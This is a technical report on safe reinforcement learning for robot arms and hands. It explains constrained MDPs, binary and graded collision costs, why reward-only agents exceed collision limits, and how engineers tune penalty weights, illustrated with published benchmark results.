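# Safe reinforcement learning with cost constraints for robot manipulation

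## Manipulation policies, costs and collision limits

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. Instead of programming a robot arm's movements, an engineer writes a reward, a number that scores what the arm does from moment to moment, and a learning algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The approach appeals to people who work on manipulation (grasping, moving and assembling things with arms and hands) because the contact between a gripper and an object is very hard to model by hand. But an arm that is learning to seat a part can strike the fixture that holds the workpiece, strain its own wrist or hit somebody. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such events under a stated limit, and most of its methods begin by recording danger as a separate number, the cost.

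### State, action, reward

Control proceeds in short steps. At step *t* the controller reads the state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which for an arm usually means joint angles and velocities, the position of the object, and sometimes contact forces or camera images. The policy, written π, turns that state into an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, a list of continuous numbers such as target joint angles or motor torques. The arm moves, a new state follows, and the agent receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. After *H* steps, or earlier if the task ends, the episode is over. The return is the sum of its rewards,

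$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop 50 times a second on the Indy7, a six-joint arm meant to work near people. Each action is a small change to each joint position. The reward function gives a positive reward for bringing the gripper close to a target pose and a small penalty for jerky commands.

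*ReDMan* (Geng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of simulated tasks for dexterous robot hands. In one task, two hands must lift two bottles out of a tight row of five. The reward at each step is 20 times the height of the two bottles, minus the distance of each hand from the cap it should grip. The reward does not depend on the other three bottles, which should stay where they are. A reward-only agent is one trained on a signal like this, with no safety term.

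### Learning from stored experience

Physical robots are slow and wear with every trial, so it matters how much an algorithm learns from each movement. On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) need new data for nearly every policy update. Off-policy algorithms can keep learning from data collected under earlier versions of the policy. They store this data in a replay buffer as transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

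An off-policy actor-critic method trains two neural networks on this store. The actor is the policy. The critic, *Q(s, a)*, estimates the return that will follow if the arm takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on under the current policy. To train the critic, the algorithm draws a batch of old transitions and computes for each one a target,

$$y = r_t + \gamma\, \bar Q(s_{t+1}, a'), \qquad a' \text{ from the current actor,}$$

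then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between *Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)* and *y*. The bar marks a slowly moving copy of the critic, the target network, which keeps the target from jumping about as the critic changes. The actor's turn comes next. For states from the buffer, the algorithm nudges the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

Old data can train a new policy because the buffer supplies only the situation and the consequence of one past action, and the current actor chooses every action after that, starting with *a'*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the actor's update likewise does not need importance sampling, the reweighting that other methods apply to data from a different policy, because it uses the actor's own action probabilities.

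The three best-known methods of this family differ in how the actor chooses actions and in how much the algorithm relies on the critic's estimates. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) has a deterministic actor, which outputs one action per state and is trained to maximise the critic's value estimates. It explores by adding noise to the action. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, called DDPG extremely difficult to stabilise, and in their simulated locomotion tests it made no progress on the Ant and Humanoid robots. Part of the problem with methods of this kind is that maximising the critic's estimates pushes the actor towards actions whose value the critic overestimates.

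TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) extends DDPG with a remedy for that optimism, along with other changes. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. SAC (soft actor-critic) takes over the pair of critics but has a stochastic actor, which outputs a probability distribution over actions, and it changes the objective. To the reward at each step it adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out that distribution is:

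$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The critic's target and the actor's loss change to match. In the target, SAC subtracts α log π(*a'* | *s<sub>t+1</sub>*) from the critic's value of the next action, and the actor minimises the average of α log π(*a* | *s*) − *Q(s, a)*. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. As α goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the method, notes that one can divide the rewards by α instead of multiplying the log π term by it. The scale of the reward therefore affects SAC in a way it does not affect an ordinary agent, which matters if a large safety penalty is later subtracted from that reward.

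The entropy bonus improves exploration, but it rewards varied actions near a fixture as much as anywhere else, unless the critic has learned that some of those actions reduce return. It can also make the arm behave differently in training and testing. Haarnoja and colleagues sampled actions from the SAC policy to collect training data but used its mean action for evaluation, so a collision count from one phase may not apply to the other.

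Choosing α by hand was fiddly, so the 2018 follow-up automated it. The user sets a minimum average entropy, and training raises α when the policy's entropy is below that minimum and lowers α when it is above. This is a constrained problem in which α acts like the Lagrange multiplier for a collision limit.

Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) used SAC to train a physical three-finger hand with nine joints to turn a valve to a set position. Learning took 3 hours with the valve's angle as input, compared with the 7.4 hours earlier work had reported for PPO on the same task. It took 20 hours from raw camera images. *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019) also used SAC for arm tasks, and *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (2025) still trains a physical robot with the same critic and actor losses.

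### The constrained Markov decision process

None of these three algorithms has a place for a limit. The standard way to make one is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It leaves the reward alone and attaches to every step a second number, the cost *c<sub>t</sub>*, which is never negative and records unsafe events, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, write the problem for a dexterous hand as

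$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

In this setting, the state is the configuration of the hand and object, the action is a command to the hand, the reward measures progress on the task, and *d* is the cost limit. An off-policy agent needs few changes to handle costs. It stores the cost with each transition and trains a second critic, the cost critic, to predict future cost, using the same kind of target that the first critic uses for reward.

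The symbol 𝔼 is an average over episodes, so *d* does not limit the cost of any single episode. A policy can far exceed *d* in one episode and still satisfy the constraint if its cost is low enough in the others. Yu and colleagues' method also tracks *d* minus the discounted cost so far within each episode, because a hand that builds up cost in the first second may have no allowance left for the remaining ones. A negative value means that the episode has already exceeded *d*, whatever the average may be.

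The other feature is the discount. With γ = 0.998, a value recently used for dexterous hands, a collision at step 500 has about 0.37 times the weight of one at step 0. Late collisions therefore count less toward a discounted limit, which is odd if the fixture is just as expensive at the end of the episode. Geng and colleagues sum costs without a discount when they evaluate a policy, and their figure is a plain count.

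Published cost limits can be well above zero. On the ReDMan tasks that restrict finger joints during a ball throw, the limits on average cost per episode are 30 and 40, where each unit is one time step in which a joint is outside its permitted range. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated navigation and running tasks for mobile robots, used a limit of 25 for its constrained algorithms.

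### One requirement, five constraints

The instruction "Do not hit the fixture" can be written as a constraint in at least five ways, which permit different robot behavior.

A CMDP limits expected cumulative cost. It permits collisions as long as they are few enough on average, regardless of how they are distributed over episodes.

A state-wise constraint requires *c<sub>t</sub>* ≤ *D* at every step *t*. If the cost is 1 for contact and *D* is zero, the arm must never touch the fixture. If the cost is contact force and *D* is 50 newtons, the gripper may press on the fixture with 49 newtons indefinitely.

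A peak limit requires the largest cost in an episode to stay below *D*. If this must hold in every episode, it is equivalent to the limit on every step. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) argue for this form in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because an episode with a small total cost can still contain one severe violation. Under their strict definition, no state that the policy has any chance of reaching may exceed the limit. They train on a softer version, an estimate of the expected peak, because the strict one is difficult to evaluate and can be pessimistic. The two versions are equivalent when the robot's motion is deterministic. Their published tests include a cart that balances a pole, which is very different from an arm in contact with a workpiece.

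Averages creep back into state-wise limits quite often, and they change what the limit permits. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, a method for training dexterous hands under several limits at once, first state their limit as a bound on the *expected* cost at each step. To train on it, they keep a running maximum *M<sub>t</sub>* of the costs so far and charge the policy only for increases,

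$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t,\qquad M_0=0.$$

If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, the charges are 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the peak cost of 0.9. Because the peak is now an ordinary sum, a critic can learn it like any other. Training then bounds the expected peak, which is stricter than the original bound on the expected cost at each step. If a policy strikes the fixture once per episode, at a random one of 100 steps and with a cost of 10, the expected cost at each step is only 0.1, but the peak is 10 in every episode. The expected peak is still an average over episodes, however, so nine episodes with no cost and one with a peak of 10 average to 1.

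A bound on the probability of any collision ignores both number and severity. It asks what share of episodes contain at least one contact, and permits up to that share. Once an episode has gone wrong, nothing in the constraint distinguishes a brush from a crash, or one crash from ten. Lee and colleagues estimate something close to this probability with a learned critic *V*, which obeys

$$V(s)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma V(s')\big],$$

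where *s'* is the next state and the cost *c* is 0 or 1. A collision sets the value to 1 and cuts off the rest of the sum, so that only the first collision counts. (The discount makes distant collisions look less likely than they are.) The policy itself they trained under ordinary cumulative limits.

The last candidate is a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes. This permits bad episodes but limits how bad they can be as a group. Lee and colleagues considered a CVaR formulation but decided against it because it requires tuning risk settings and training critics that learn a whole distribution.

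Two invented policies show how much these readings differ. Policy A touches the fixture in one of 100 episodes, pressing on it for 20 steps with up to 120 newtons of force. Policy B touches the fixture in 20 of 100 episodes, each time for one step at 15 newtons.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.25 contact steps per episode on average | 0.2, passes | 0.2, passes |
| No contact at any step | fails | fails |
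| Peak force of at most 50 N in every episode | 120 N, fails | 15 N, passes |
| Contact in at most 5% of episodes | 1%, passes | 20%, fails |
| At most 2 contact steps on average in the worst 5% of episodes | 4, fails | 1, passes |

The two policies have the same average cost. The policy that might bend the fixture scores better under the probability bound, while the one that touches it constantly scores better under CVaR. When each contact step costs 1 and there is no discount, the share of episodes with any contact cannot exceed the average number of contact steps per episode. A tight limit on the average therefore bounds the probability of a collision, but it does not determine how long or hard the contact will be.

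### Binary and graded costs

All of this depends on what the cost records, and most published manipulation costs are binary. The costs below come from simulated training environments, though Lee and colleagues then tested their policy on a real Indy7.

| Robot and task | What sets the cost to 1 |
|---|---|
| Two hands pass a ball, "Safety Joint" (Geng and colleagues) | The forefinger's sideways joint leaves ±10°, half its mechanical range |
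| Same task, "Safety Finger" | That joint leaves ±10°, or either of two bending joints leaves 22.5° to 67.5° |
| Two hands throw a ball through a hole in a wall | The ball hits the wall |
| Two hands lift two bottles from a row | A hand or a lifted bottle touches another bottle |
| Two hands sweep with a broom | The broom touches a chair and moves it |
| Indy7 arm reaches a target (Lee and colleagues) | The robot's body collides; or, as separate costs, the tool region comes within 0.025 m of an obstacle, the gripper exceeds 0.5 m/s, or a joint exceeds 80% of its speed limit |

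Small details in these definitions determine which contacts are penalized. A broom that rubs against the chair without moving it incurs no cost. The 0.025 m margin on the Indy7's tool applies only in what Lee and colleagues call Protective mode. In Engage mode the tool may touch things, because a gripper has to touch an object to pick it up. For an arm that has to seat a part in a fixture, the cost function has to specify where contact is allowed, with which part of the tool, and at what stage of the job.

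A binary cost is easy to interpret because a limit of 30 means 30 bad time steps. But it counts time steps rather than accidents, so the total depends on the control rate. Pressing on the fixture for half a second adds 25 to the cost at 50 steps a second and 50 at 100 steps a second. Changing the control rate without adjusting the limit *d* therefore changes the safety requirement.

A binary cost also assigns the same value to a graze and a crash, and it stays at zero until contact. The cost critic therefore has to learn the danger of approaching the fixture entirely from buffered transitions that contain a collision. The Indy7's margin improves on this by triggering the cost before contact, but the cost is still binary, so a clearance of 0.026 m is treated the same as one of half a metre.

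A graded cost increases gradually instead of switching on at a threshold. It can be based on clearance, for example max(0, 1 − *x*/*m*), where *x* is the arm's distance from the fixture and *m* is a margin. With a margin of 5 cm, the cost is 0.5 at 2.5 cm and 1 at contact. The cost can also be based on force above a tolerated level. A clearance cost gives warning before contact, but it also penalizes an arm that is working safely a centimetre from the fixture. Force is a closer measure of harm, but it registers only once the harm has begun. ReDMan has two tasks, grasping and reorienting an object, whose costs are meant to discourage excessive force, but Geng and colleagues describe these costs only in words and give no threshold in newtons.

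For MDPO, Zhou and colleagues replaced ReDMan's binary costs with continuous ones, to give the learner a denser signal and to reflect how severe a violation is. They then set two limits on the same cost, 35 for the expected cumulative cost and 1 for the peak. The peak limit would have had no effect on the original costs, which never exceed 1. With continuous costs, it rules out severe violations that the cumulative limit allows. A single step with a cost of 30 and thirty steps with a cost of 1 have the same sum, and both are within the limit of 35, but only the first exceeds the peak limit. Zhou and colleagues show that a peak limit *D* makes the cumulative limit *d* redundant when *D* ≤ (1 − γ)*d*. At their settings that would require a peak limit of at most 0.07, so the guarantee does not apply and a policy has to meet both limits.

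The new graded costs are harder to interpret than a count of violations. The MDPO paper says they preserve the safety meaning of each task but gives no formula for them, so it is hard to convert a peak of 1 into degrees of joint angle, let alone a total of 35. Its results are also not directly comparable with earlier ReDMan figures, which count violations. Engineers who train with a graded cost would do well to report the plain collision count too.

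### A fast route and a slow route

This example was invented for this report, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An arm carries parts past a fixture by one of two routes. The fast route has a return of 10 and hits the fixture exactly once per episode. The slow route has a return of 6 and never hits it. Each collision has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and the limit is an average of 0.25 collisions per episode.

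Let *p* be the share of episodes in which the policy takes the fast route. Then

$$\text{return}=10p+6(1-p)=6+4p,\qquad \text{cost}=p\le 0.25 .$$

Return grows with *p*, so the best policy sets *p* as high as the limit allows. It takes the fast route a quarter of the time and has a return of 7.

No policy that always takes the same route can do this, because the fast route breaks the limit and the slow route gives up a point of return. Haarnoja and colleagues remark that without constraints, in a fully observed problem, the policy with the best expected return is deterministic. A limit on average cost changes that, and here the best policy chooses between the routes at random, with fixed probabilities. The arithmetic is simple because expected return and expected cost are both linear in the probability of taking the fast route, and this linearity under mixing holds for CMDPs in general. Mukhopadhyay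 and colleagues point out that peak constraints lack this property; if the policy takes the fast route in even one episode in a thousand, the worst case is already a full collision.

Over 1,000 episodes, the best policy hits the fixture about 250 times and complies with the collision limit throughout. These collisions are part of the optimal solution to the problem as specified, not the result of failed learning or of stopping training too early. A better algorithm would find that solution more reliably.

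Other readings of the requirement give different answers. If the limit of 0.25 applies to each episode separately, the arm can never take the fast route, because even one collision would exceed the limit. If it applies to the average over the worst 10% of episodes, the arm may take the fast route in only 2.5% of all episodes, for a return of 6.1. If the limit on the average over all episodes is zero, the arm must always take the slow route, for a return of 6. A limit on this average rules out collisions in individual episodes only when it is zero. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if the probability of a collision is zero.

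## What agents trained on reward alone do at the limit, and why

Without the safety limit, the best policy in the two-route example is to take the fast route in every episode, because it earns a return of 10 and the other route earns 6. An arm trained on reward alone therefore hits the fixture once per episode, four times the permitted average of 0.25. On a real task, nobody knows the two returns in advance, so engineers train a reward-only agent and count its collisions.

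### The baseline run

A fair baseline uses the same robot, algorithm and networks as the constrained agents it is compared with. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) compares plain TD3 on a mobile robot with constrained methods that all use the same TD3 backbone and hyperparameters, so only the treatment of the constraint differs.

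The simulator computes and logs the cost at every step, but the learner never receives it. After training, the engineer freezes the policy, runs a fixed number of test episodes and compares the logged cost with the limit. Results vary a lot between training runs, so it is worth repeating both training and testing with several random seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents with up to 20 seeds on *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated safety tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the average final score extended about 40% to either side with three seeds and 22% with five.

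Ending an episode at the first collision, a common setting in simulators, distorts the baseline of an agent trained on reward alone, because it changes how much total reward the agent gets when it collides. If the reward is positive at each step, the agent loses all later reward, so ending the episode acts as a collision penalty. If the reward is −1 per step until the part is seated, a collision stops the negative rewards, and the agent may learn to crash early. Letting the episode continue after contact avoids both effects.

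Logging only the average force can hide unsafe peaks. *PAC-ACT* (2026) reports contact forces over 50 episodes of a manipulation task with a safety threshold of 60 newtons. One of the policies, Diffusion Policy, had learned by imitating demonstrations. Its median force was 6.76 newtons and only 2% of its readings exceeded the threshold, but 56% of its episodes contained at least one such reading. Logs should therefore include the peak force in each episode as well as the mean. *ContactRL* (2025) reports both for an arm that touches a human hand.

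Violations of the robot's own hardware limits need to be recorded separately, because a log of collisions alone would miss them. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) compares a fully constrained policy with one trained without soft constraints, on a simulated robot that both moves about and manipulates objects. The policy trained without soft constraints exceeded the knee-torque limit 13.92% of the time, against 0.006% for the fully constrained policy, and the joint-deviation limit 38.60% of the time, against 6.45%.

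### Mobile robots

The clearest numbers for reward-only SAC come from mobile robots. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, a method that learns safe behaviour from human demonstrations, and compares it with ordinary SAC and PPO agents on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks: driving to goals among hazards, circling within a boundary, pressing buttons and pushing a block. The comparison used three seeds and 40 test episodes, and a person steering by keyboard supplied demonstrations that incurred no cost. Values after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

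| Task | SAC return | SAC cost | PPO cost, two configurations | Human return, at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 | 49 ± 2 | 61 ± 8 and 57 ± 2 | 11.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 | 392 ± 4 | 250 ± 218 and 409 ± 3 | 24.3 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 | 299 ± 21 | 460 ± 7 and 432 ± 40 | 14.1 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 | 245 ± 29 | 317 ± 53 and 239 ± 23 | 7.5 |

Measured against the limit of 25 that Safety-Gymnasium used for its constrained algorithms, SAC's costs are between two and sixteen times too high.

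These costs did not always come with a higher reward. SAC earned more reward than the human driver in the first three tasks, but in CarPush2 the person earned five times as much as SAC without touching a hazard. The SAC agent had not learned to push the block well, and it incurred a cost of 245. Papadopoulos and Vouros call CarPush2 a manipulation task, but the robot is a small car with no arm or gripper.

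Tomilin and colleagues ran reward-only PPO on eight simulated tasks, mostly driving and walking, with ten seeds and 128 test episodes. They counted an agent as safe if its average cost stayed below 25. PPO was safe in two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest. In one episode of their goal-reaching task, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of them and reached 31. An advantage of about 6% is enough for a reward-only agent to prefer driving through hazards, because its objective doesn't penalize cost.

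### Arms

Results on arms are fewer and more mixed. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained reward-only SAC with 15 seeds on a simulated three-joint arm that plays air hockey. The arm must hit a puck towards the opponent's goal while staying within its joint limits and the boundaries of the table. The cost at each step is the amount by which the arm exceeds a constraint, or zero if it exceeds none.

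The final SAC policy kept to the constraints when it controlled the arm through joint velocities, but when it used accelerations it still violated them and played better as a result. A simulated quadrotor, which follows a moving target past a large cylinder, also violated its constraints at the end of training. Magliano and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy is safe in some tasks and unsafe in others. The performance gain from violating the constraints seems to have been modest, since they report similar final performance for their own constrained agent, which corrects risky actions before execution.

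The researchers also tried air hockey with a simulated KUKA iiwa, a full-size industrial arm, but plain SAC could not learn the task, so there is no reward-only cost to report. They attribute the failure to the task being too complex for an agent that cannot use the constraint information. If so, the constraints helped the other agents learn by ruling out many useless movements.

Another simulated arm stayed below its cost limit on average without any safety training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety-Critical Coordinated Tasks*, Khan, Feng and colleagues had a Panda arm pick up objects and place them in a cabinet while an obstacle stood in the workspace. Each step in contact with the obstacle had a cost of 1. Reward-only PPO had an average cost of 13.11, and a constrained version of PPO had 10.96. Both are well below the cost limit of 25 in the training settings,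 so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the constrained method can enforce a limit. Without a spread across seeds, it is also hard to know whether the difference of about two contact steps is more than chance.

In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulation add-on that gives every object a health value, which starts at 100 and falls with excessive force, heat or spilt liquid. They trained PPO from scratch to put a plate in its place. With task reward alone, almost none of the test episodes ended in safe completion, which requires both task success and a health above 95 for every object. That figure does not show how many episodes failed because of damage and how many because the plate never reached its place. But when training included a damage penalty, the safe completion rate rose to over 80%, so PPO was able to learn a safe way of doing the task.

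### When collisions make no difference to return

The most basic cause of violations is that the objective omits the cost. If two policies have the same return and differ only in their collisions, training does not favor either one. In ReDMan's bottle-lifting task, for example, knocking over one of the other three bottles does not reduce the hand's reward if it still lifts the correct pair as quickly.

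Chance settles such ties in most algorithms, through the random initial weights of the networks and the order in which experience arrives. SAC settles them in a more orderly way. Suppose the agent chooses between two grasps, and the critic values them at *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. The policy that maximises expected return plus the entropy bonus picks the first with probability

$$P_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_1-Q_2)/\alpha}} .$$

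If two options have equal value, the agent chooses each with probability one half, whatever the temperature α. An arm with two grasps that earn the same return, one of which brushes the neighbouring bottle, therefore brushes it in half of all training episodes. Only a difference in return can change these probabilities. With returns of 10 and 6 and α at 1, the agent takes the lower-return option in about 2% of episodes.

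When the arm can earn about the same return with or without collisions, the cost in the logs varies independently of return. Several seeds reach about the same return with very different collision counts, or the count rises and falls late in a run while the return stays flat. The test is to start the arm repeatedly from the same position and compare the returns of episodes with and without contact. If they match, a small safety term could change the behaviour with almost no loss of performance.

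### When contact shortens the path

Often they do not match. Touching, scraping or forcing something can get the job done sooner, and an ordinary discount makes sooner better even if the reward contains no term for speed. Suppose an arm receives a single reward of 10 for seating a part, with γ = 0.99. A path that stays clear of the fixture takes 40 steps and one that scrapes along it takes 30. Their returns are

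$$10\times0.99^{40}\approx 6.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times0.99^{30}\approx 7.4 .$$

The arm learns to scrape, and a better learning algorithm would learn it faster.

The goal-reaching robot that drove through hazards is one such case, and the quadrotor may be another. Its target flies in a figure of eight, which crosses itself at the centre, and the cylinder stands in the middle of the room. A drone that stays close to the target therefore presumably has to enter the forbidden zone. The conflict is clearer in *CRAX*'s circling task, because reward-only PPO spent an entire episode orbiting at the rewarded radius, outside the permitted boundary.

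Household manipulation has many such shortcuts, such as slamming a door or forcing a drawer. Balaji and colleagues designed most of their 32 tasks so that a robot could use either an easy strategy that risks damage or a more careful one. The benchmark is therefore useful for exposing the problem but a poor measure of how often it arises in ordinary work.

When contact helps the agent earn more reward, cost and return rise together during training. The cost remains when the engineer switches off exploration noise for testing, and it tends to occur at the same point on the path across episodes. More training does not remove the cost and may well increase it, as the agent gets better at using contact as a shortcut.

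### Noise during training

An agent has to vary its actions at random to learn, and some of the variations end in contact even if the path it is converging on is perfectly clear. Small errors add up over an episode. Imagine an arm whose intended path passes 2 cm from the fixture for 50 steps, and treat the noise, crudely, as an independent sideways displacement at each step with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The chance of reaching the fixture is about 2.3% per step. Over 50 steps it is

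$$1-(1-0.023)^{50}\approx 0.69 .$$

More than two thirds of the training episodes contain a collision, although the mean action never leads to one. SAC's automatic temperature keeps entropy near a set minimum, so these collisions may continue for as long as training does.

On a physical machine, these collisions matter even if the final policy is harmless. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a method for industrial assembly, notes that exploration during contact can easily produce large, destructive forces. It adds that such events cut episodes short and skew the agent's training data. For example, an arm that keeps aborting halfway through an insertion collects little experience of the second half.

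In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the observations and actions of simulated locomotion agents with a safety component that scales down risky actions. After a million training steps, the cumulative cost was 412 without added noise and 312 at the lowest noise level. At the highest level, cost roughly doubled to 849 and return fell from 2,571 to 1,510. However, these agents were not trained on reward alone, and sensor noise is different from exploration.

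When sampling noise causes the collisions, they are frequent while the agent samples its actions and rare when the same frozen policy uses its mean action. The log also shows them scattered along the path rather than clustered at one spot. If contact reduces return, the agent can learn to keep enough clearance to absorb this noise, so that collisions during training fall too, but it has no incentive to do so if contact does not affect return.

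### Errors in the critic

An off-policy actor can also move towards contact because the critic overestimates the value of doing so. The actor learns to favour the actions the critic rates highest, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. If ten actions all have a true value of 5 and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 6.5. The errors tend to be largest where the replay buffer holds the least data, such as beside a fixture the arm has seldom approached. The paired critics of TD3 and SAC only partly correct this, because both learn from the same buffer and can be wrong about the same unfamiliar action.

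A violation that occurs because the critic overrates an action should correct itself. The arm tries the action, the disappointing result goes into the buffer, and the critic lowers its estimate. The log would show a burst of contact that then declines, with no rise in return. Just before the burst, the critic's predicted return for those actions would be higher than the return the arm then collects. An agent that trains only on a fixed set of old data never gets this correction.

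There is little evidence that overestimation accounts for much of the cost in finished policies. SafeQIL caps the critic's values in states unlike those in the demonstrations, and Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on PointGoal1 with and without the cap. The average cost was 34 with the cap and 29 without it, so the cap did not lower the average. It did make the results more consistent, with a standard deviation across seeds of 2.7 compared with 14 without it. SafeQIL also penalizes the agent for entering unfamiliar states, so neither version was trained on reward alone.

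### Is off-policy learning to blame?

Of these causes, only critic error is particular to off-policy actor-critic methods. PPO also explores at random and uses a learned value estimate, but it adjusts the probabilities of actions the robot has taken rather than searching a critic for the action with the highest estimated value. If off-policy learning were the main source of violations, reward-only PPO should be clearly safer than reward-only SAC.

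In the tests by Papadopoulos and Vouros, SAC had a lower cost and a higher return than both PPO configurations in PointGoal1 and CarButton1. In the other two tasks, its cost fell between theirs. These results do not suggest that SAC is more dangerous than PPO, but they cannot establish that it is safer, because each agent had only three seeds and one PPO configuration trained for comparatively few steps. Tomilin and colleagues also found that SAC, with and without a safety multiplier, matched the performance of its on-policy counterparts on their benchmark, at about a third of the simulation speed.

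On robot arms, the plate-placing policy trained with PPO almost never completed its task safely. Imitation learning produces the same kind of failure without any reward, critic or exploration. *PAC-ACT* reports force tests in which the ACT policy had a median peak force of 105.4 newtons, well above the 60-newton threshold, and the π0.5 policy exceeded the threshold in 88% of episodes. Balaji and colleagues trained an imitation policy on mixed demonstrations of wiping a countertop. It finished the job every time, but only 35% of its episodes were free of significant damage. Like reward-only SAC, these learners train on a signal that counts a rough success the same as a gentle one.

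Replacing SAC with PPO is therefore unlikely to bring an arm within its limit. It would remove one source of error but leave the objective unchanged, and the robot would need more trials to learn the task.

### Safety by coincidence

Reward-only agents sometimes behave safely, as the velocity-controlled hockey arm did. This usually happens because collisions interfere with the task. An arm that hits a steel fixture stops moving, loses its grip or knocks the part out of line, all of which reduce return. On one task in each of the easiest and middle levels of *CRAX*, reward alone was enough to keep PPO within the limit, and it had the highest return of all the agents that stayed within it.

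How long this lasts depends on how much more the safe behavior earns than the unsafe one, and nobody has set that margin. In the two-route example, if hitting the fixture now jams the arm for a while and takes 5 off the return, the fast route is worth 5 and the slow one is still worth 6, so the reward-only agent never collides. If somebody then fits a rubber pad to the fixture that softens collisions, and each one takes off only 3, the fast route is worth 7. If training continues, the agent switches to the fast route and goes from no collisions to one in every episode, even though the reward function and the limit haven't changed.

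By the same reasoning, such an agent will tend to spare a heavy fixture, because hitting it stops the arm, but not a paper cup or a person's sleeve, which yields and does little to slow the task. In simulation, the agent may have no reason to spare fragile objects either. Balaji and colleagues note that most simulators do not model damage, so a plate that would have cracked still counts as delivered.

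A policy that is safe only by accident can become unsafe when the arm moves faster, even without further training. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 1.6 cm to stop from 0.25 m/s, but 6.3 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A policy that starts to brake 3 cm from the fixture therefore stops in time at the lower speed, but at the higher speed it hits the fixture at about 0.36 m/s.

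Momentum may also explain why only one of the two final air hockey policies was safe, even though the puck, goal and constraints were the same in both versions of the task. An arm that responds directly to velocity commands can stop almost immediately at the edge of its workspace. One that responds to acceleration commands has to start braking earlier, which slows the shot.

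## Adding collision penalties to the reward

The padded fixture became a problem because hitting it took too little off the arm's return. An engineer can correct that by taking something off for every collision. The agent then trains on

$$r'_t = r_t - w\,c_t ,$$

where *c<sub>t</sub>* is the cost and *w* is a fixed penalty weight. The actor, the critic and the replay buffer stay as they were. Adding terms to the reward in this way is called reward shaping, and it has long been the usual approach for arms. Adjei, Tasfi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Arm Manipulation with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, reviewed earlier work on arms that avoid obstacles and found that most of it simply built a reward out of several terms.

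In the two-route example, the fast route is now worth 10 − *w* and the slow one is still worth 6. If *w* is 3, the agent collides in every episode, and if *w* is 5 it never does. On a real task, nobody knows the value of *w* at which the agent switches routes, so engineers look for it by trial and error.

### Finding the weight

A first guess for the penalty weight is the return that the reward-only baseline gains through contact, divided by the discounted cost of that contact. For the arm that seats a part, scraping along the fixture raised the return from 6.7 to 7.4. If it scrapes for five steps starting at step 20, the discounted cost is about 4.0, so the paths with and without scraping are equally good at a weight of 0.7/4.0, or about 0.18. A sensible starting value is somewhat higher, say 0.4, because both numbers are estimates.

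The engineer trains a new agent with this weight and tests it the same way as the baseline, recording its success rate and cost. If the cost is above the limit, the engineer raises the weight, perhaps doubling it. If the cost is within the limit but the arm no longer finishes its task, the engineer lowers the weight. The search ends when a weight meets the limit with a tolerable success rate across several seeds. Trying five weights with five seeds each takes 25 training runs, and a change to the task or the control rate can move the break-even point and require a new search.

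Off-policy agents save a little of this work. If the replay buffer stores reward and cost separately, the engineer can recompute the shaped reward of every old transition under the new weight. The critic still has to relearn the estimates it formed under the old weight.

The shaped return can't be used to compare runs with different values of *w*, because *w* changes the return itself. Success and collisions should also be counted in the same episodes. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated Panda arm to reach a goal behind two pillars. The simulated gripper could pass through the pillars, so the plain success rate stayed near 100% even for policies that hit a pillar in 80% of episodes. Hao therefore reports a safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm reaches the goal without touching a pillar.

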